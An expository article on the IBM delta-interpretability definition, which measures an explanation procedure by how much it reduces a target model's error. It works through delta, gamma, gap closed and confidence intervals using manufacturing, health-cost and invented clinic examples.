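# Measuring the interpretability of an explanation procedure by the performance and robustness of the model it informs

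## What is measured, and the terms needed to measure it

In machine learning, interpretability usually means how well a person can understand a model, a program that has learned from data how to turn inputs (such as a patient's records) into outputs (such as a diagnosis). Interpretability has no unit, but one way to measure it is to give some information to a recipient, either a person or a simple model, and compare how many mistakes the recipient makes before and after. In 2017, Amit Dhurandhar, Vijay Iyengar, Ronny Luss and Karthikeyan Shanmugam of IBM formally defined interpretability in terms of this comparison.

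One case in *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures* (Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues, 2017) comes from a semiconductor plant. The researchers had data on 8,926 wafers, each a group of chips with thousands of production measurements, such as temperatures, pressures and gas flows. From these data they built a rule list, a series of at most four if-then statements, and showed it to the engineer who ran the process. He worked out that something was wrong with some of the gas flows and fixed it. The share of wafers within specification rose from 80% to 81%.

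The researchers measure the list's interpretability by the fall in faulty wafers, from 20 in every 100 to 19, a ratio of 0.95. The list was short enough to read, but four irrelevant rules would have been just as short. The engineer may have found it convincing, though nobody reports asking him. The fall in faulty wafers is thin evidence, because there was only one engineer, the account mentions no colleague who looked for the fault without the list, and a yield can move by a point for other reasons. But it does test the list by what its reader could then do.

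### Why researchers wanted a measure

A year earlier, Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that papers called models interpretable without defining the word. He reasoned that either everybody agreed on the meaning and nobody had written it down, or the term was ill-defined and the claims had a "quasi-scientific character". His reading of the literature pointed to the second. Some authors wanted interpretable models so that users would trust them, some wanted clues about causes, and others wanted to check decisions for fairness. A model that serves one of these purposes may not serve another. Lipton also objected to declaring whole families of models interpretable, because a linear model with very many inputs or a very deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He asked anyone claiming interpretability to define it first and, where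 the explanation comes after training, to name an objective and show that the explanation meets it.

Lipton argued that people ask for interpretations when the score a model optimises leaves out something they care about. He cites a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave asthma patients a lower risk, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. The model fitted the records but would have been dangerous as a guide to who needs care. This is also a problem for measures of interpretability based on performance, because a measure built on the ordinary test score will miss whatever that score misses. The definition given by Dhurandhar and his colleagues is flexible, but it leaves the hard part, choosing the score, to whoever runs the test. They suggest that even where a person takes no action on an explanation, there is probably some implicit measure, such as satisfaction,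 that a good explanation would raise.

In a workshop talk, *Why Interpretability*, Doshi-Velez compared wanting interpretability to wanting "good predictions", a wish that is reasonable but too vague to act on. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) then sorted the possible tests of interpretability by who takes them and how close they are to real use.

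- Real tasks with people ("application-grounded"). Doctors diagnose patients with the help of the system, and the researcher looks at the diagnoses. An important baseline here is how much an explanation written by another human would have helped.
- Simplified tasks with people ("human-grounded"). Lay participants, who are cheaper and easier to recruit, do something that keeps the essence of the real job. They might see an explanation and an input and have to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.
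- Proxies without people ("functionally-grounded"). The researcher scores a formal property, such as how few inputs a model uses, or improves the accuracy of a kind of model that people have already shown they can understand.

Proxies require the fewest resources of the three kinds of test, but they depend on the other two. A low count of inputs, for example, is evidence of interpretability only if experiments with people have shown that fewer inputs help. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore want a claim about interpretability to match the kind of test used to support it.

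The wafer case is a test on a real task with a single participant. In most of their other tests, Dhurandhar and colleagues use a machine as the recipient. This differs from the approach of Doshi-Velez and Kim, who treat even a proxy as a stand-in for a human. Dhurandhar and colleagues let any model be the recipient, so they can run the test without first deciding how much complexity a human can take in. But a gain for a linear model is evidence only about linear models, so conclusions about people still require experiments with people.

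The idea predates both papers. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts that in 1988 Donald Michie ranked learning programs in three levels. A weak learner improves its own predictions from data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols, and an ultra-strong learner teaches it to a person, who then performs measurably better than they would have after studying the data alone. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, explain that definitions from the 1990s tended to keep only accuracy because comprehensibility, unlike accuracy, was hard to measure. Michie's baseline is stricter than the one in the wafer case. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, calculate the improvement as the mean score of a group that studied the machine's explanation minus the mean score of a separate group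 that studied only examples, so that practice and the passage of time affect both groups alike.

The field has still not reached agreement. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) find that it lacks agreed standards of evaluation, and they propose judging work by the decisions it makes possible. Of the 15 practitioners interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), seven treated "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms.

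### The observer, the teacher and the pupil

The longer paper *TIP* (Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues, 2017, revised 2018) gives the fullest statement of the IBM definition. It begins with an observer who wants to know whether a piece of information meant anything to its recipient. If the two can communicate, the observer can ask. In general they cannot, and a linear model, for example, has no way to report what it has learned. The observer can then only test the recipient before and after it receives the information and compare the results. *TIP* argues that this is true even when observer and recipient are the same person, because people find out whether they have understood something by trying to use it.

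They compare this to a parent judging a teacher by how well a child does on the same task before and after a lesson. If the child does worse afterwards, they call the teacher interpretable but bad, since the lesson evidently got something across. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) found this effect in people. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, participants learning a simple board game played worse after receiving explanations from an overly complex machine-learned strategy than people who had learned unaided.

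A task is necessary because, according to the IBM paper, anything that anyone can put into words would otherwise count as an explanation of everything else. The task ties the information to the thing it is supposed to explain.

If the explanation is the only thing that differs between the two tests, a change in the model's score shows that the explanation affected the model. An unchanged score is much weaker evidence that it had no effect, since the test may not have covered what the explanation conveyed, or the model may already have been scoring near the maximum.

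### The terms, with one example

Suppose a clinic wants to predict which patients will miss their appointments. The receptionist uses a decision tree with at most two yes/no questions. The clinic also has a larger program that combines several hundred trees and is more accurate but far harder to follow. An algorithm uses the larger program's confidence in each past case to give the clearest cases more weight, and the clinic retrains the small tree on the reweighted cases. The numbers below are invented.

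| Model | Wrong predictions on 100 ordinary records | Wrong predictions on the same records with some entries mistyped |
|---|---|---|
| Small tree before | 20 | 30 |
| Small tree after | 16 | 22 |
| Large program | 10 | not needed |

The *procedure* is whatever produces and communicates the information. Here it is the reweighting algorithm, and in the semiconductor plant it was the method that built the rule list. The *target model* is the recipient whose performance the researcher measures, which is the small tree here and the engineer in the plant. The information usually comes from a *complex model*, here the large program, although the IBM definition does not require one. After retraining, the small tree is the *informed target model*.

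The informed target model must stay in the same *hypothesis class*, the set of models that the target model may become. For the clinic, this is the set of all trees with at most two questions. Without this condition, the clinic could replace the small tree with the large program and report a large gain. The condition also limits what counts as information. A linear model is a weighted sum of its inputs, so a procedure can change the weights or the choice of inputs, but the model cannot use a discovery about how two inputs interact.

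A *loss* is a rule that scores each output against the right answer, with higher scores for worse outputs. The clinic's loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. For someone forecasting medical bills, the loss would depend on how far the forecast was from the actual bill. The *test distribution* (the IBM papers call it the target distribution) is the population of cases the recipient should do well on, and the 100 records are a sample from it. *Error* is the average loss, so the small tree's error starts at 0.20.

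*Delta* is the error afterwards divided by the error before, 16/20 or 0.8 here, and smaller is better. *Gamma* is the same ratio for robustness. Mistyped entries cause ten extra mistakes in the old tree and six in the new one, so gamma is 0.6. *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models* (2021) also uses the term delta-interpretability, but there it means that two systems' outputs lie within a distance delta of each other.

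The *gap closed* is the gain as a share of the initial gap between the target model and the complex model. The small tree began ten mistakes behind the large program and made up four, so it closed 40% of the gap. Dhurandhar and colleagues report roughly 25% on a set of home-loan applications. Their accuracies give about 22% for a decision tree (from 71.1% to 71.6%, with the complex model at 73.4%) but only 14% for the other target model, a naive Bayes classifier, which started much further behind.

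All of this depends on the *reference answers*, which are what the researcher counts errors against. The clinic used what patients actually did, but it could have used the large program's predictions. If the old tree disagreed with the large program on 20 records and the new tree disagreed on 14, delta would be 0.7 for the same retraining. The IBM group's table of results mixes the two kinds of reference answers. One entry, for trees that predict diabetes, is based on agreement with a complex model. Agreement was 0.85 for an ordinary tree and 0.94 for a tree extracted from that model, which gives a delta of 0.4. Most of the other entries score the recipient on the task itself.

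That rate of agreement is *fidelity*, 86% for the clinic's new tree. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what determined the complex model's output. If the large program relies on a patient's history of missed visits, an explanation that cites distance from the clinic may match most predictions because the two are correlated, but it would still be unfaithful. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) finds that both words are used for the same property, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes how to test faithfulness as an open question.

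*Simulatability* is how well someone can predict a model's outputs. Lipton used the term more strictly, for a model simple enough that a person could work through every calculation in reasonable time. The usual measure now, as in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is the probability of a correct prediction with the explanation minus the probability without it. The *simulator* is the person or machine making the predictions. If the receptionist correctly predicts the large program's output 70 times in 100 without explanations and 80 times with them, the difference is 0.10. Some of that difference may come from *label leakage*, in which the explanation reveals the output. For example, an explanation that begins "this patient will not come because" lets the receptionist predict correctly without learning anything about how the program works.

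*Comprehensibility* is how easily a person can follow a model, and researchers often approximate it by the model's size or number of inputs. A model consisting of two questions is easier to follow than one consisting of several hundred decision trees. *GFGE* (2026) stresses that following a model is different from following an explanation of it. Neither guarantees that the explanation is true to the model or useful to its reader.

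### One prediction or the whole model

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish local interpretability, which concerns a single prediction, from global interpretability, which concerns the whole model. A patient who wants to know why the clinic rang her twice is asking a local question, while a manager who wants to know what drives missed appointments in general is asking a global one. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that local interpretability suits someone who must justify a decision, and global interpretability suits someone doing science or looking for bias.

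The IBM definition covers both local and global understanding through the choice of test distribution. To measure local understanding, the researcher gives more weight to cases that resemble the one in question and computes the error on those. The same method works for any group between a single case and the whole population. Local and global results can differ. The clinic's total fell from 20 mistakes to 16, but mistakes among patients under 25 could have risen from two to four, which would make the new tree worse than the old one for young patients. A good explanation of one case also may not apply to similar cases. Lipton gives the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Changing a single pixel may produce a quite different map.

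### People as recipients and people as sources

"Human-informed model" can mean a person who has received information, like the engineer with his four rules. The person is then the target model, and delta is computed from that person's errors before and after receiving the information. The term can also mean a simple model that has received information from a person. The person is then the procedure, and delta is computed from the simple model's errors. The definition allows this because the information can come from any source. In curriculum learning, for instance, a learner meets easy examples before hard ones, and Dhurandhar and colleagues note that a human typically decides which examples are easy. They add that the learner sometimes becomes much more complex in the process. A researcher would have to prevent that before computing delta, to keep the learner within its hypothesis class.

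An improvement in the model is easy to confuse with an improvement in a person's understanding when a person is involved. In a second manufacturing case, Dhurandhar and colleagues used a neural network to improve a decision tree because the plant's engineer was comfortable with trees. The delta they report is for the tree, and they did not measure whether the engineer understood his process any better afterwards.

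## Computing the gain in performance

The gap closed measures how close the target model has come to the complex one, which delta cannot show because the definitions behind it leave out the complex model's error.

### Definitions 2.1 and 2.2

Let M be the target model, H its hypothesis class, and e(M) its average loss on the test distribution. Under Definition 2.1 in the IBM papers, a procedure is δ-interpretable (δ is the Greek letter delta) if it produces a model M′ that still belongs to H and satisfies

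e(M′) ≤ δ × e(M).

The inequality means that the target model's error after it is informed is at most delta times its error before, on the same test distribution and under the same loss. Definition 2.2 adds a complex model, C, and requires the procedure to derive its information from C. The inequality stays the same and does not include e(C).

Definition 2.2 changed between versions. In 2017, Dhurandhar and colleagues applied it to the complex model, which was delta-interpretable relative to M if a procedure existed that achieved the inequality. Their 2018 revision applies it to the procedure, relative to the pair of models C and M. The older definition is hard to test because an experiment can try only a few procedures, and a better one may exist. A measured 0.9 would show that the complex model's delta is at most 0.9, but no number of failed attempts to find a better procedure could rule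 out a much lower value. Under the newer definition, the researcher rates the procedure she ran. The revision still uses the old wording in places, such as where it calls the complex model in the home-loan test "(0.98,0)-interpretable" (the second number is gamma). It is safer to read such figures as ratings of the procedure.

Because the definition is an inequality, a procedure that is 0.8-interpretable is also 0.9-interpretable. Any procedure that keeps M in its class satisfies the definition for some large enough delta, provided M made some errors. Calling a procedure "delta-interpretable" without giving the number therefore rules nothing out. The number to report is the smallest delta that satisfies the definition, e(M′)/e(M). A figure caption in both versions describes delta as the fraction by which performance improves, but that contradicts the definition, because when delta is 0.8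 the error has fallen by 20%, not 80%.

Because H is fixed, delta cannot fall below e*/e(M), where e* is the error of the best model in H, however accurate the complex model is. Dhurandhar and colleagues illustrate this with simulated points of two classes on either side of a curve. The accuracy of their target model, a straight line, rose from 76.6% to 78.2%, a delta of 0.93. The complex model, which classifies each point by its nearest neighbours and so can follow the curve, reached 85.6%.

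### Three published gains

The IBM papers' running example comes from health insurance. Chang and Weiner (2010), in *An in-depth assessment of a diagnosis-based risk adjustment model*, used claims from Taiwan's national insurance programme to predict what each of 164,562 people would cost in 2003 from their diagnoses in 2002. They fitted their models on a random 70% of the people and measured the error on the rest. The loss was the absolute difference between predicted and actual spending, and the error was the average loss divided by mean spending, which was about 14,700 New Taiwan dollars, or US$460.

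The target model was a linear regression on 32 broad groups of diagnoses and facts such as age and sex. Its error was 103.64%, so its predictions missed by slightly more than the average person's annual cost. The complex model used 264 narrower disease categories and had an error of 96.52%. Adding 19 of those categories, picked by a stepwise selection procedure, reduced the target model's error to 95.83%.

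δ = 95.83 / 103.64 = 0.925

This improvement is roughly US$36 per person per year. Dhurandhar and colleagues consider it significant because the insured population is so large.

It is debatable whether the hypothesis class stayed fixed, since the target model went from 32 diagnostic inputs to 51. Dhurandhar and colleagues concede that the class changed in terms of VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of models is, but argue that experts can still follow a model with this many inputs. That is reasonable if the researcher sets a limit in advance, say 60 inputs. Without one, she could keep adding categories until the target model had all 264 and count every step as a gain. The limit is especially important here because Chang and Weiner used linear regression for the complex model too, and the two models differ only in their inputs.

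In the second case, Dhurandhar and colleagues predicted whether a molecule's smell fell above or below the middle of a pleasantness scale. They had data on hundreds of molecules, with thousands of chemical features for each and pleasantness ratings averaged over almost 50 people. The target model was a lasso, a linear model that gives most of its inputs zero weight, and its error was 0.32. After they reweighted its training cases using a more accurate model's confidence, the error fell to 0.26.

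δ = 0.26 / 0.32 = 0.81

A variant of the same procedure reached an error of 0.27, a delta of 0.84. These errors are given to only two decimal places, so rounding alone could put the first delta anywhere from 0.78 to 0.84.

In the third case, the semiconductor plant, yield counts successes, so it must first be converted into faulty wafers, which gives a delta of 19/20, or 0.95. Dhurandhar and colleagues treat a travel company's sales in the same way. In simulations, a new policy for recommending products raised the normalised conversion rate, a measure of how often visitors bought something, from 0.3377 to 0.6167. Subtracting each figure from 1 and dividing the new result by the old gives a delta of 0.3833/0.6623, or 0.579. This subtraction requires a highest possible score. Yield cannot exceed 100%, but profit has no ceiling, so a delta for profit would depend on the one the researcher chose.

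### Ranking procedures

For the same target model, test distribution and loss, a lower delta means a better procedure. In *Improving Simple Models with Confidence Profiles*, Dhurandhar, Shanmugam and colleagues (2018) compared five procedures on a decision tree that predicts whether an etching process at a semiconductor plant has removed too little metal from a wafer, too much, or the right amount. They trained the tree on the first 70% of about 100,000 wafers and tested it on the most recent 30%. The tree alone was right 74.3% of the time, and the complex model, a neural network, 91.2%. The deltas and shares below follow from the paper's accuracies.

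| What the procedure did with the network | Tree's accuracy afterwards | Delta | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained the tree on the network's softened outputs (distillation) | 75.6% | 0.95 | 8% |
| Weighted training cases by the network's final confidence | 77.1% | 0.89 | 17% |
| Extracted a tree from the network | 77.5% | 0.88 | 19% |
| Weighted cases by confidence averaged over several layers | 87.3% | 0.49 | 77% |
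| Learned the weights from those layers' confidence | 87.4% | 0.49 | 78% |

The ranking of the three weighting methods may not hold for another target model. The same researchers also used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with shortened versions of a larger network as the target models. Learned weights gave the lowest delta for the smallest target model (0.84, against 0.87 and 0.88 for the other two methods) but the highest for one about half the size of the large network (0.93, against 0.87 and 0.88).

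Distillation made all four small networks worse. The smallest went from 26.85 errors per 100 photographs to 34.16, a delta of 1.27, and the others had deltas between 1.13 and 1.25. A delta above 1 means that the procedure made the target model worse. Distillation slightly improved the decision tree, so the result applies only to the combination of procedure, target model and task that the researchers tested.

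Anyone comparing published deltas should recompute them from the errors. The 2017 paper gives a delta of 0.24 for MMD-critic, a method that picks representative examples from a dataset, here one of handwritten digits. The 2018 revision gives 0.92 for what appears to be the same test, and the accuracies in its text (74.1% before, 76.3% after) support 0.92. For K-medoids, another method in that test, the revision's table gives 0.73, but the accuracies in its text give 0.80.

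### Gap closed

Delta measures improvement over the target model's starting point. The gap closed sets that improvement against the complex model's initial lead:

gap closed = (e(M) − e(M′)) / (e(M) − e(C)).

Two of the cases above have a delta of about 0.89, but their simple models closed different fractions of the gap to the complex model. Weighting by final confidence raised the manufacturing tree's accuracy from 74.3% to 77.1%. The tree's complex model had an accuracy of 91.2%, so the tree closed 2.8 points of a 16.9-point gap, or 17%. The same weighting raised the accuracy of the largest of the small CIFAR-10 networks from 79.90% to 82.09%. The large CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 84.5%, so the small one closed 2.19 points of a 4.6-point gap, or 48%.

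The two measures are linked by the ratio of the complex model's error to the target model's original error. If r = e(C)/e(M), then

gap closed = (1 − δ) / (1 − r).

Here r is the delta that the target model would need to match the complex model. It is 0.34 for the tree and 0.77 for the small network, so the same 11% fall in error covers much less of the gap for the tree. A third possible measure is the share of the complex model's accuracy that the informed target model reaches. This makes the result look better but is less useful, since the tree's share is 85% after the procedure but was already 81% before.

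In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) use the same arithmetic under the name "performance gap recovered". They trained a strong language model on answers from a weaker one and asked how far the strong model would surpass its teacher. They subtract the weak model's performance from the strong student's, then divide by the difference in performance between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers. A score of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. With GPT-4 as the student and a model at the level of GPT-2 as the teacher, the student typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. Burns and colleagues start from the teacher's performance, whereas the gap closed in the IBM setting starts from what the recipient could do before.

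*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) writes the formula in terms of excess risk, the error beyond that of the best possible model. Subtracting unavoidable errors changes delta but not the gap closed, because they cancel in both of the gap's differences. In the clinic example, the small tree went from 20 mistakes to 16, and the large program made 10. If no model could have avoided five of those mistakes, the small tree's avoidable mistakes fell from 15 to 11. Delta improves from 0.80 to 0.73, while the gap closed stays at 40%. A researcher who knows that some reference answers are wrong should say whether she has subtracted those cases.

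The gap closed can exceed 100%. In the health-cost case, the informed target model had a lower loss than the complex model (95.83% against 96.52%) and closed 7.81/7.12, or 110%, of the gap, possibly because a regression with 264 disease categories fits more of the noise in its training data than one with 51 diagnostic inputs. The result also depends on the loss. Chang and Weiner report the share of variation in spending that each model explains, which penalises large misses more heavily. On that measure, delta is about 0.87 and the gap closed is about 95%, so the complex model performs slightly better.

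Similar results occur in weak-to-strong training. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) includes a mathematics test on which the weak model scored 11.4% and the strong model trained on correct answers, called the "ceiling", scored 19.6%. The best weakly supervised model scored 21.8%, a gain over the weak model equal to 127% of the gap between the other two. Like this ceiling, the complex model is a reference point that a target model can outperform.

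The measure fails when the complex model is no better than the target model. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) leaves the score out in such cases. In one of them, the weak model scored 0.894 and the supposed ceiling 0.891, so a student that beat both with 0.900 would have recovered minus 200% of the gap. Very small gaps are also a problem. For hospital stays alone, the health-cost procedure had a delta of 0.97, close to no improvement, but closed 182% of the gap because the complex model's lead was so small.

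### When the starting error is close to zero

A ratio of errors exaggerates small improvements in models that were already accurate. A target model that goes from 99% to 99.5% accuracy has halved its errors, so delta is 0.5. One that goes from 50% to 55% has a delta of 0.9. In 1,000 cases, the first model makes 5 fewer mistakes and the second makes 50 fewer. If the target model made no mistakes to begin with, delta is undefined.

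Which of the two gains is better depends on the use. Halving the errors may be the right description when each remaining mistake is serious and hard to remove, as in a safety check. For a clinic that wants to fill appointments, the number of mistakes avoided matters more. Neither δ nor 1 − δ, the share of errors removed, distinguishes these situations on its own. Normalized simulatability gain, a score for explanations, likewise divides an improvement by the room for improvement. Reporting both errors along with the ratio solves the problem and requires no extra measurement, since both are needed to compute the ratio.

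Delta is also unstable when the starting error is small. A target model with 99% accuracy on 100 test cases starts with one mistake. If the informed target model happens to make two, delta is 2, and if it makes none, delta is 0.

### Attaching a confidence interval

A researcher usually tests the target model on the same cases before and after the explanation informs it. The calculation should allow for correlation between the two errors, since the two versions often fail on the same cases. Hirji and Fagerland (2011), in *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data*, work through an example with 60 matched pairs of patients with severe sepsis, in which one patient of each pair also had a fungal infection. Of the infected patients, 42 died, and of the others, 30 died. The ratio of the second number to the first is 0.71. From the number of pairs in which only one patient died,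 they obtain a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.95.

The same calculation works for delta when each prediction is either right or wrong. Let b be the number of cases that only the old model got wrong, and c the number that only the new one got wrong. The standard error of the logarithm of delta is then

SE = √[(b + c) / (old mistakes × new mistakes)],

and the interval runs from δ ÷ exp(1.96 × SE) to δ × exp(1.96 × SE).

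Suppose that both trees got 12 of the clinic's 100 records wrong, only the old tree got another 8 wrong, and only the new tree got another 4 wrong. Delta is 16/20, or 0.8, and the standard error of its logarithm is √(12/320), or 0.19. The interval is 0.55 to 1.17, so the new tree might still be worse than the old one. With the same proportions in 1,000 records, the interval narrows to between 0.71 and 0.90.

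The yields before and after the engineer's repair come from different wafers, so the researcher needs a formula for independent samples. *An Epidemiologic Approach for Estimating Risk Reduction and Asymptotic Power* derives the usual one, in which the standard error is the square root of 1/(old mistakes) − 1/(old cases) + 1/(new mistakes) − 1/(new cases). The IBM papers do not give the number of wafers behind the two yields. With 10,000 wafers before the repair and 10,000 after, the interval for the delta of 0.95 would be 0.90 to 1.005, so even with that many wafers, chance could just about explain a one-point rise in yield.

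When the loss is an amount, such as the error in a predicted medical bill, a bootstrap is the simplest method. The researcher randomly draws cases from the test set, with replacement, to make a sample of the same size. She keeps each case's old and new losses together, divides the mean new loss by the mean old loss, and repeats the whole process about 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the ratios is the interval. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox for comparing a model's performance across groups of patients, offers this method for any performance measure.

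Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, used simulations to find out when such intervals can be trusted. The ordinary bootstrap works well if the mean in the denominator is more than three times its standard error. If each of the model's answers is either right or wrong, this requires about nine mistakes before the model receives the information, or about 900 test cases for a model with 99% accuracy. Below that, Franz recommends Fieller's method, which works even when the denominator is close to zero. Sometimes its interval has no upper limit, because the data are compatible with a starting error of zero and hence with a ratio of any size. In one published example, Fieller's method gave an upper limit of 498, while the other methods Franz applied gave upper limits below 10.

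Franz also found two common shortcuts unreliable. The first is to compute a ratio for each case or participant and average the ratios. A few people who made almost no mistakes beforehand can then dominate the result, and the interval can become less accurate as the sample grows. The second is to divide by the average starting error as though it were known exactly, which often makes the interval too narrow. For repeated tests, the IBM papers avoid the first problem by averaging the errors across all test sets before applying the definition.

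These conditions are harder to meet for the gap closed, because its denominator is a difference between two errors. In the clinic, the large program made 10 fewer mistakes than the small tree. That difference is at most 3.3 times its standard error, and less if the program also got wrong some cases that the tree got right. The clinic's 40% is therefore a rough figure, and the 182% for hospital stays needs even more caution.

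Very uneven losses also require larger samples. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) examined how quickly bootstrap intervals become reliable as test sets grow. The skewness of the scores, or how far a few extreme values stretch the distribution to one side, explained about 48% of the variation in speed. Medical spending is extremely skewed. In Chang and Weiner's data, the costliest fifth of people averaged around 59,000 New Taiwan dollars in 2003, and the least costly fifth averaged 233. Their test set of about 49,000 people is probably large enough, but a few hundred patients from one hospital might not be.

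All these intervals account only for the choice of test cases, but retraining the same model can also change its error, especially for neural networks. The CIFAR-10 accuracies are averages of about four training runs, with a margin of 0.34 points for the largest small network before weighting. These margins are labelled standard deviations in one IBM paper and 95% confidence intervals in the other. With four runs, the usual large-sample formula makes the two almost equal, but correcting for so few runs would widen the intervals by about 60%. The margins also leave out the uncertainty from the choice of the 9,500 test photographs, which is about 0.8 points either way at an accuracy of 80%. A careful report would repeat the training and resample the test cases.

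### Extensions

Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest three extensions to the definition. The first covers several test distributions at once and takes the largest delta among them:

δ = max(δ₁, …, δₖ).

Using the maximum delta across groups as the combined delta guards against a procedure that helps on average but harms one group. If the clinic's mistakes among patients under 25 rose from two to four while those among older patients fell from 18 to 12, the separate deltas would be 2.0 and 0.67, and the combined delta would be 2.0 instead of the 0.8 found by pooling all patients. However, the maximum often comes from the smallest group, where chance has the most influence. Even if the new tree repeated both of the old tree's mistakes on young patients, the interval for that 2.0 would run from roughly 0.75 to 5.3. *meval* notes a related difficulty, that defining groups by several attributes at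 once, such as age and sex, multiplies the number of groups and makes some very small. A researcher who uses the maximum should choose the groups in advance and give an interval for each.

The second extension is a tolerance, α, for differences too small to matter in practice. Two procedures count as equivalent if their deltas differ by no more than α. With a tolerance of 0.05, the two procedures for predicting pleasant smells (0.81 and 0.84) would be equivalent, as would the two best procedures for the manufacturing tree. Dhurandhar and colleagues call the resulting groups equivalence classes, but the rule does not always produce consistent groups. Deltas of 0.80 and 0.84 are equivalent, and so are 0.84 and 0.88, but 0.80 and 0.88 are not. Fixed bands, such as 0.80 to 0.85, avoid this inconsistency but separate close values on either side of a boundary. Dhurandhar and colleagues also allow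 the tolerance to vary with delta, which would help when the error is near zero, where a large change in the ratio may amount to very few cases.

The third extension covers information that reduces the amount of data a model needs without changing its final error. Suppose the clinic's small tree normally needs 2,000 past records to get down to 20 mistakes in 100, but needs only 1,200 after the procedure has weighted them. Delta is 1 because the final error is the same, even though the tree needed 40% fewer records. To measure this saving, the researcher trains the target model on samples of increasing size, with and without the information, and finds the sample size at which each series reaches the same error. Dhurandhar and colleagues propose a similar measure for training time, which counts how many passes through the weighted data a model needs to match the accuracy it reaches without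 the weights. They suggest it for devices with little power, where shorter training is useful even if the model is no more accurate.

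## Choosing the target model, the starting point and the task

A researcher can change delta a great deal without changing the procedure, by giving the information to a different target model, measuring from a different starting point or scoring a different task. All three vary across Dhurandhar and colleagues' comparison table. Its main entries are below, with the starting point used for each.

| Information | Target model | What counts as an error | Starting point | Delta |
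|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 disease categories | Linear regression | Size of the miss in predicted health costs | The same regression with broader diagnoses | 0.925 |
| Another network's softened outputs | Deep neural network | Misread digit | The same network with ordinary training | 1.27 |
| Examples picked by MMD-critic | Nearest-prototype classifier | Misread digit | Examples picked at random | 0.92 |
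| Examples picked by K-medoids | Nearest-prototype classifier | Misread digit | Examples picked at random | 0.80 (printed as 0.73) |
| Words highlighted by LIME | Sparse logistic regression | Important word missed | Words picked at random | 0.1 |
| New recommendation policy | Existing recommendation policy | Shortfall in normalised conversion rate | The existing policy | 0.579 |
| List of up to four rules | Engineer | Faulty wafer | Yield before the repair | 0.95 |
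| Decision set | Student | Wrong answer to a true/false question | Guessing | 0.06 |
| Tree extracted from a complex model | "Human" | Disagreement with the complex model | Ordinary tree | 0.4 |

Two deltas are comparable only if they share a target model, a starting point, a score and a set of cases. In this table, only the two ways of picking examples of digits meet that condition. The table therefore can't be used to rank the decision set far ahead of the engineer's rule list, even though their deltas are 0.06 and 0.95. The 0.06 means that students who could see some rules answered questions about those rules better than chance. The 0.95 means that a factory made fewer faulty wafers, and Dhurandhar and colleagues value even a small rise in yield in billions of dollars.

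### The target model

How much a procedure can achieve depends on what information its recipient can use. Suppose young patients tend to miss morning appointments and older patients tend to miss afternoon ones. A linear model cannot represent this interaction, so information about it leaves delta at 1. A small tree can split on age and then on appointment time, so its delta may fall well below 1. A nearest-prototype classifier, which gives each new case the label of the most similar stored example, could use the information only through better-chosen examples. The receptionist could use it by remembering the pattern.

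Any model can be the recipient, so a delta may have nothing to do with human understanding, as with the deep neural network's delta of 1.27 in the table.

Many researchers nevertheless use simple models as stand-ins for people, because testing a decision tree costs less than testing a doctor. Some evidence suggests that this can work if the stand-in has the right limits. According to Patil, Zhu and colleagues in *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, people sort new things into categories by recalling a small set of examples. The researchers used a model of how people learn to choose training examples for human participants, who performed best when the model assumed a learner of limited capacity.

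A model does not have human limits on memory and calculation just because it is small. Fitting a decision tree of depth four uses every training case, and a regression is computed exactly however many inputs it has. Before relying on a simple model as a stand-in for people, a researcher could test three or four explanation procedures on both the model and a modest number of people, and check whether the procedures rank in the same order for both.

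### How much a person can take in

The best-known proposed human limit is about seven items in short-term memory. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest target models that make simple use of no more than seven pieces of information. However, it is hard to decide what counts as one piece. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. An engineer also doesn't have to memorise a list of rules if he has a written copy to consult.

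Another proposed measure is Boolean complexity, the length of the shortest logical formula equivalent to a concept. The psychologist Jacob Feldman found in 2000 that a concept's difficulty rises in proportion to its Boolean complexity. If every patient lives either nearby or far away, the rule "missed the last visit and lives nearby, or missed the last visit and lives far away" reduces to "missed the last visit". Because the measure ignores needless wording, it can understate how difficult a rule is for people, who have to read the version in front of them.

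Lage and colleagues measured how people cope with different kinds of complexity by asking 900 people online to apply sets of if-then rules about the food or medicine an alien needs. Each additional concept, such as a named combination of symptoms, added about six seconds to participants' response time, and each extra line added about one second. Repeating the same symptoms in more rules had no clear effect. Participants were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the combination each time instead of naming it, although named concepts might be expected to help, since grouping letters into familiar units helps memory.

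None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they believe this is why the effects appeared in response times instead. A delta computed from wrong answers would have missed differences of up to 20 seconds per question. The loss has to include response time if the purpose of an explanation is to save the reader time.

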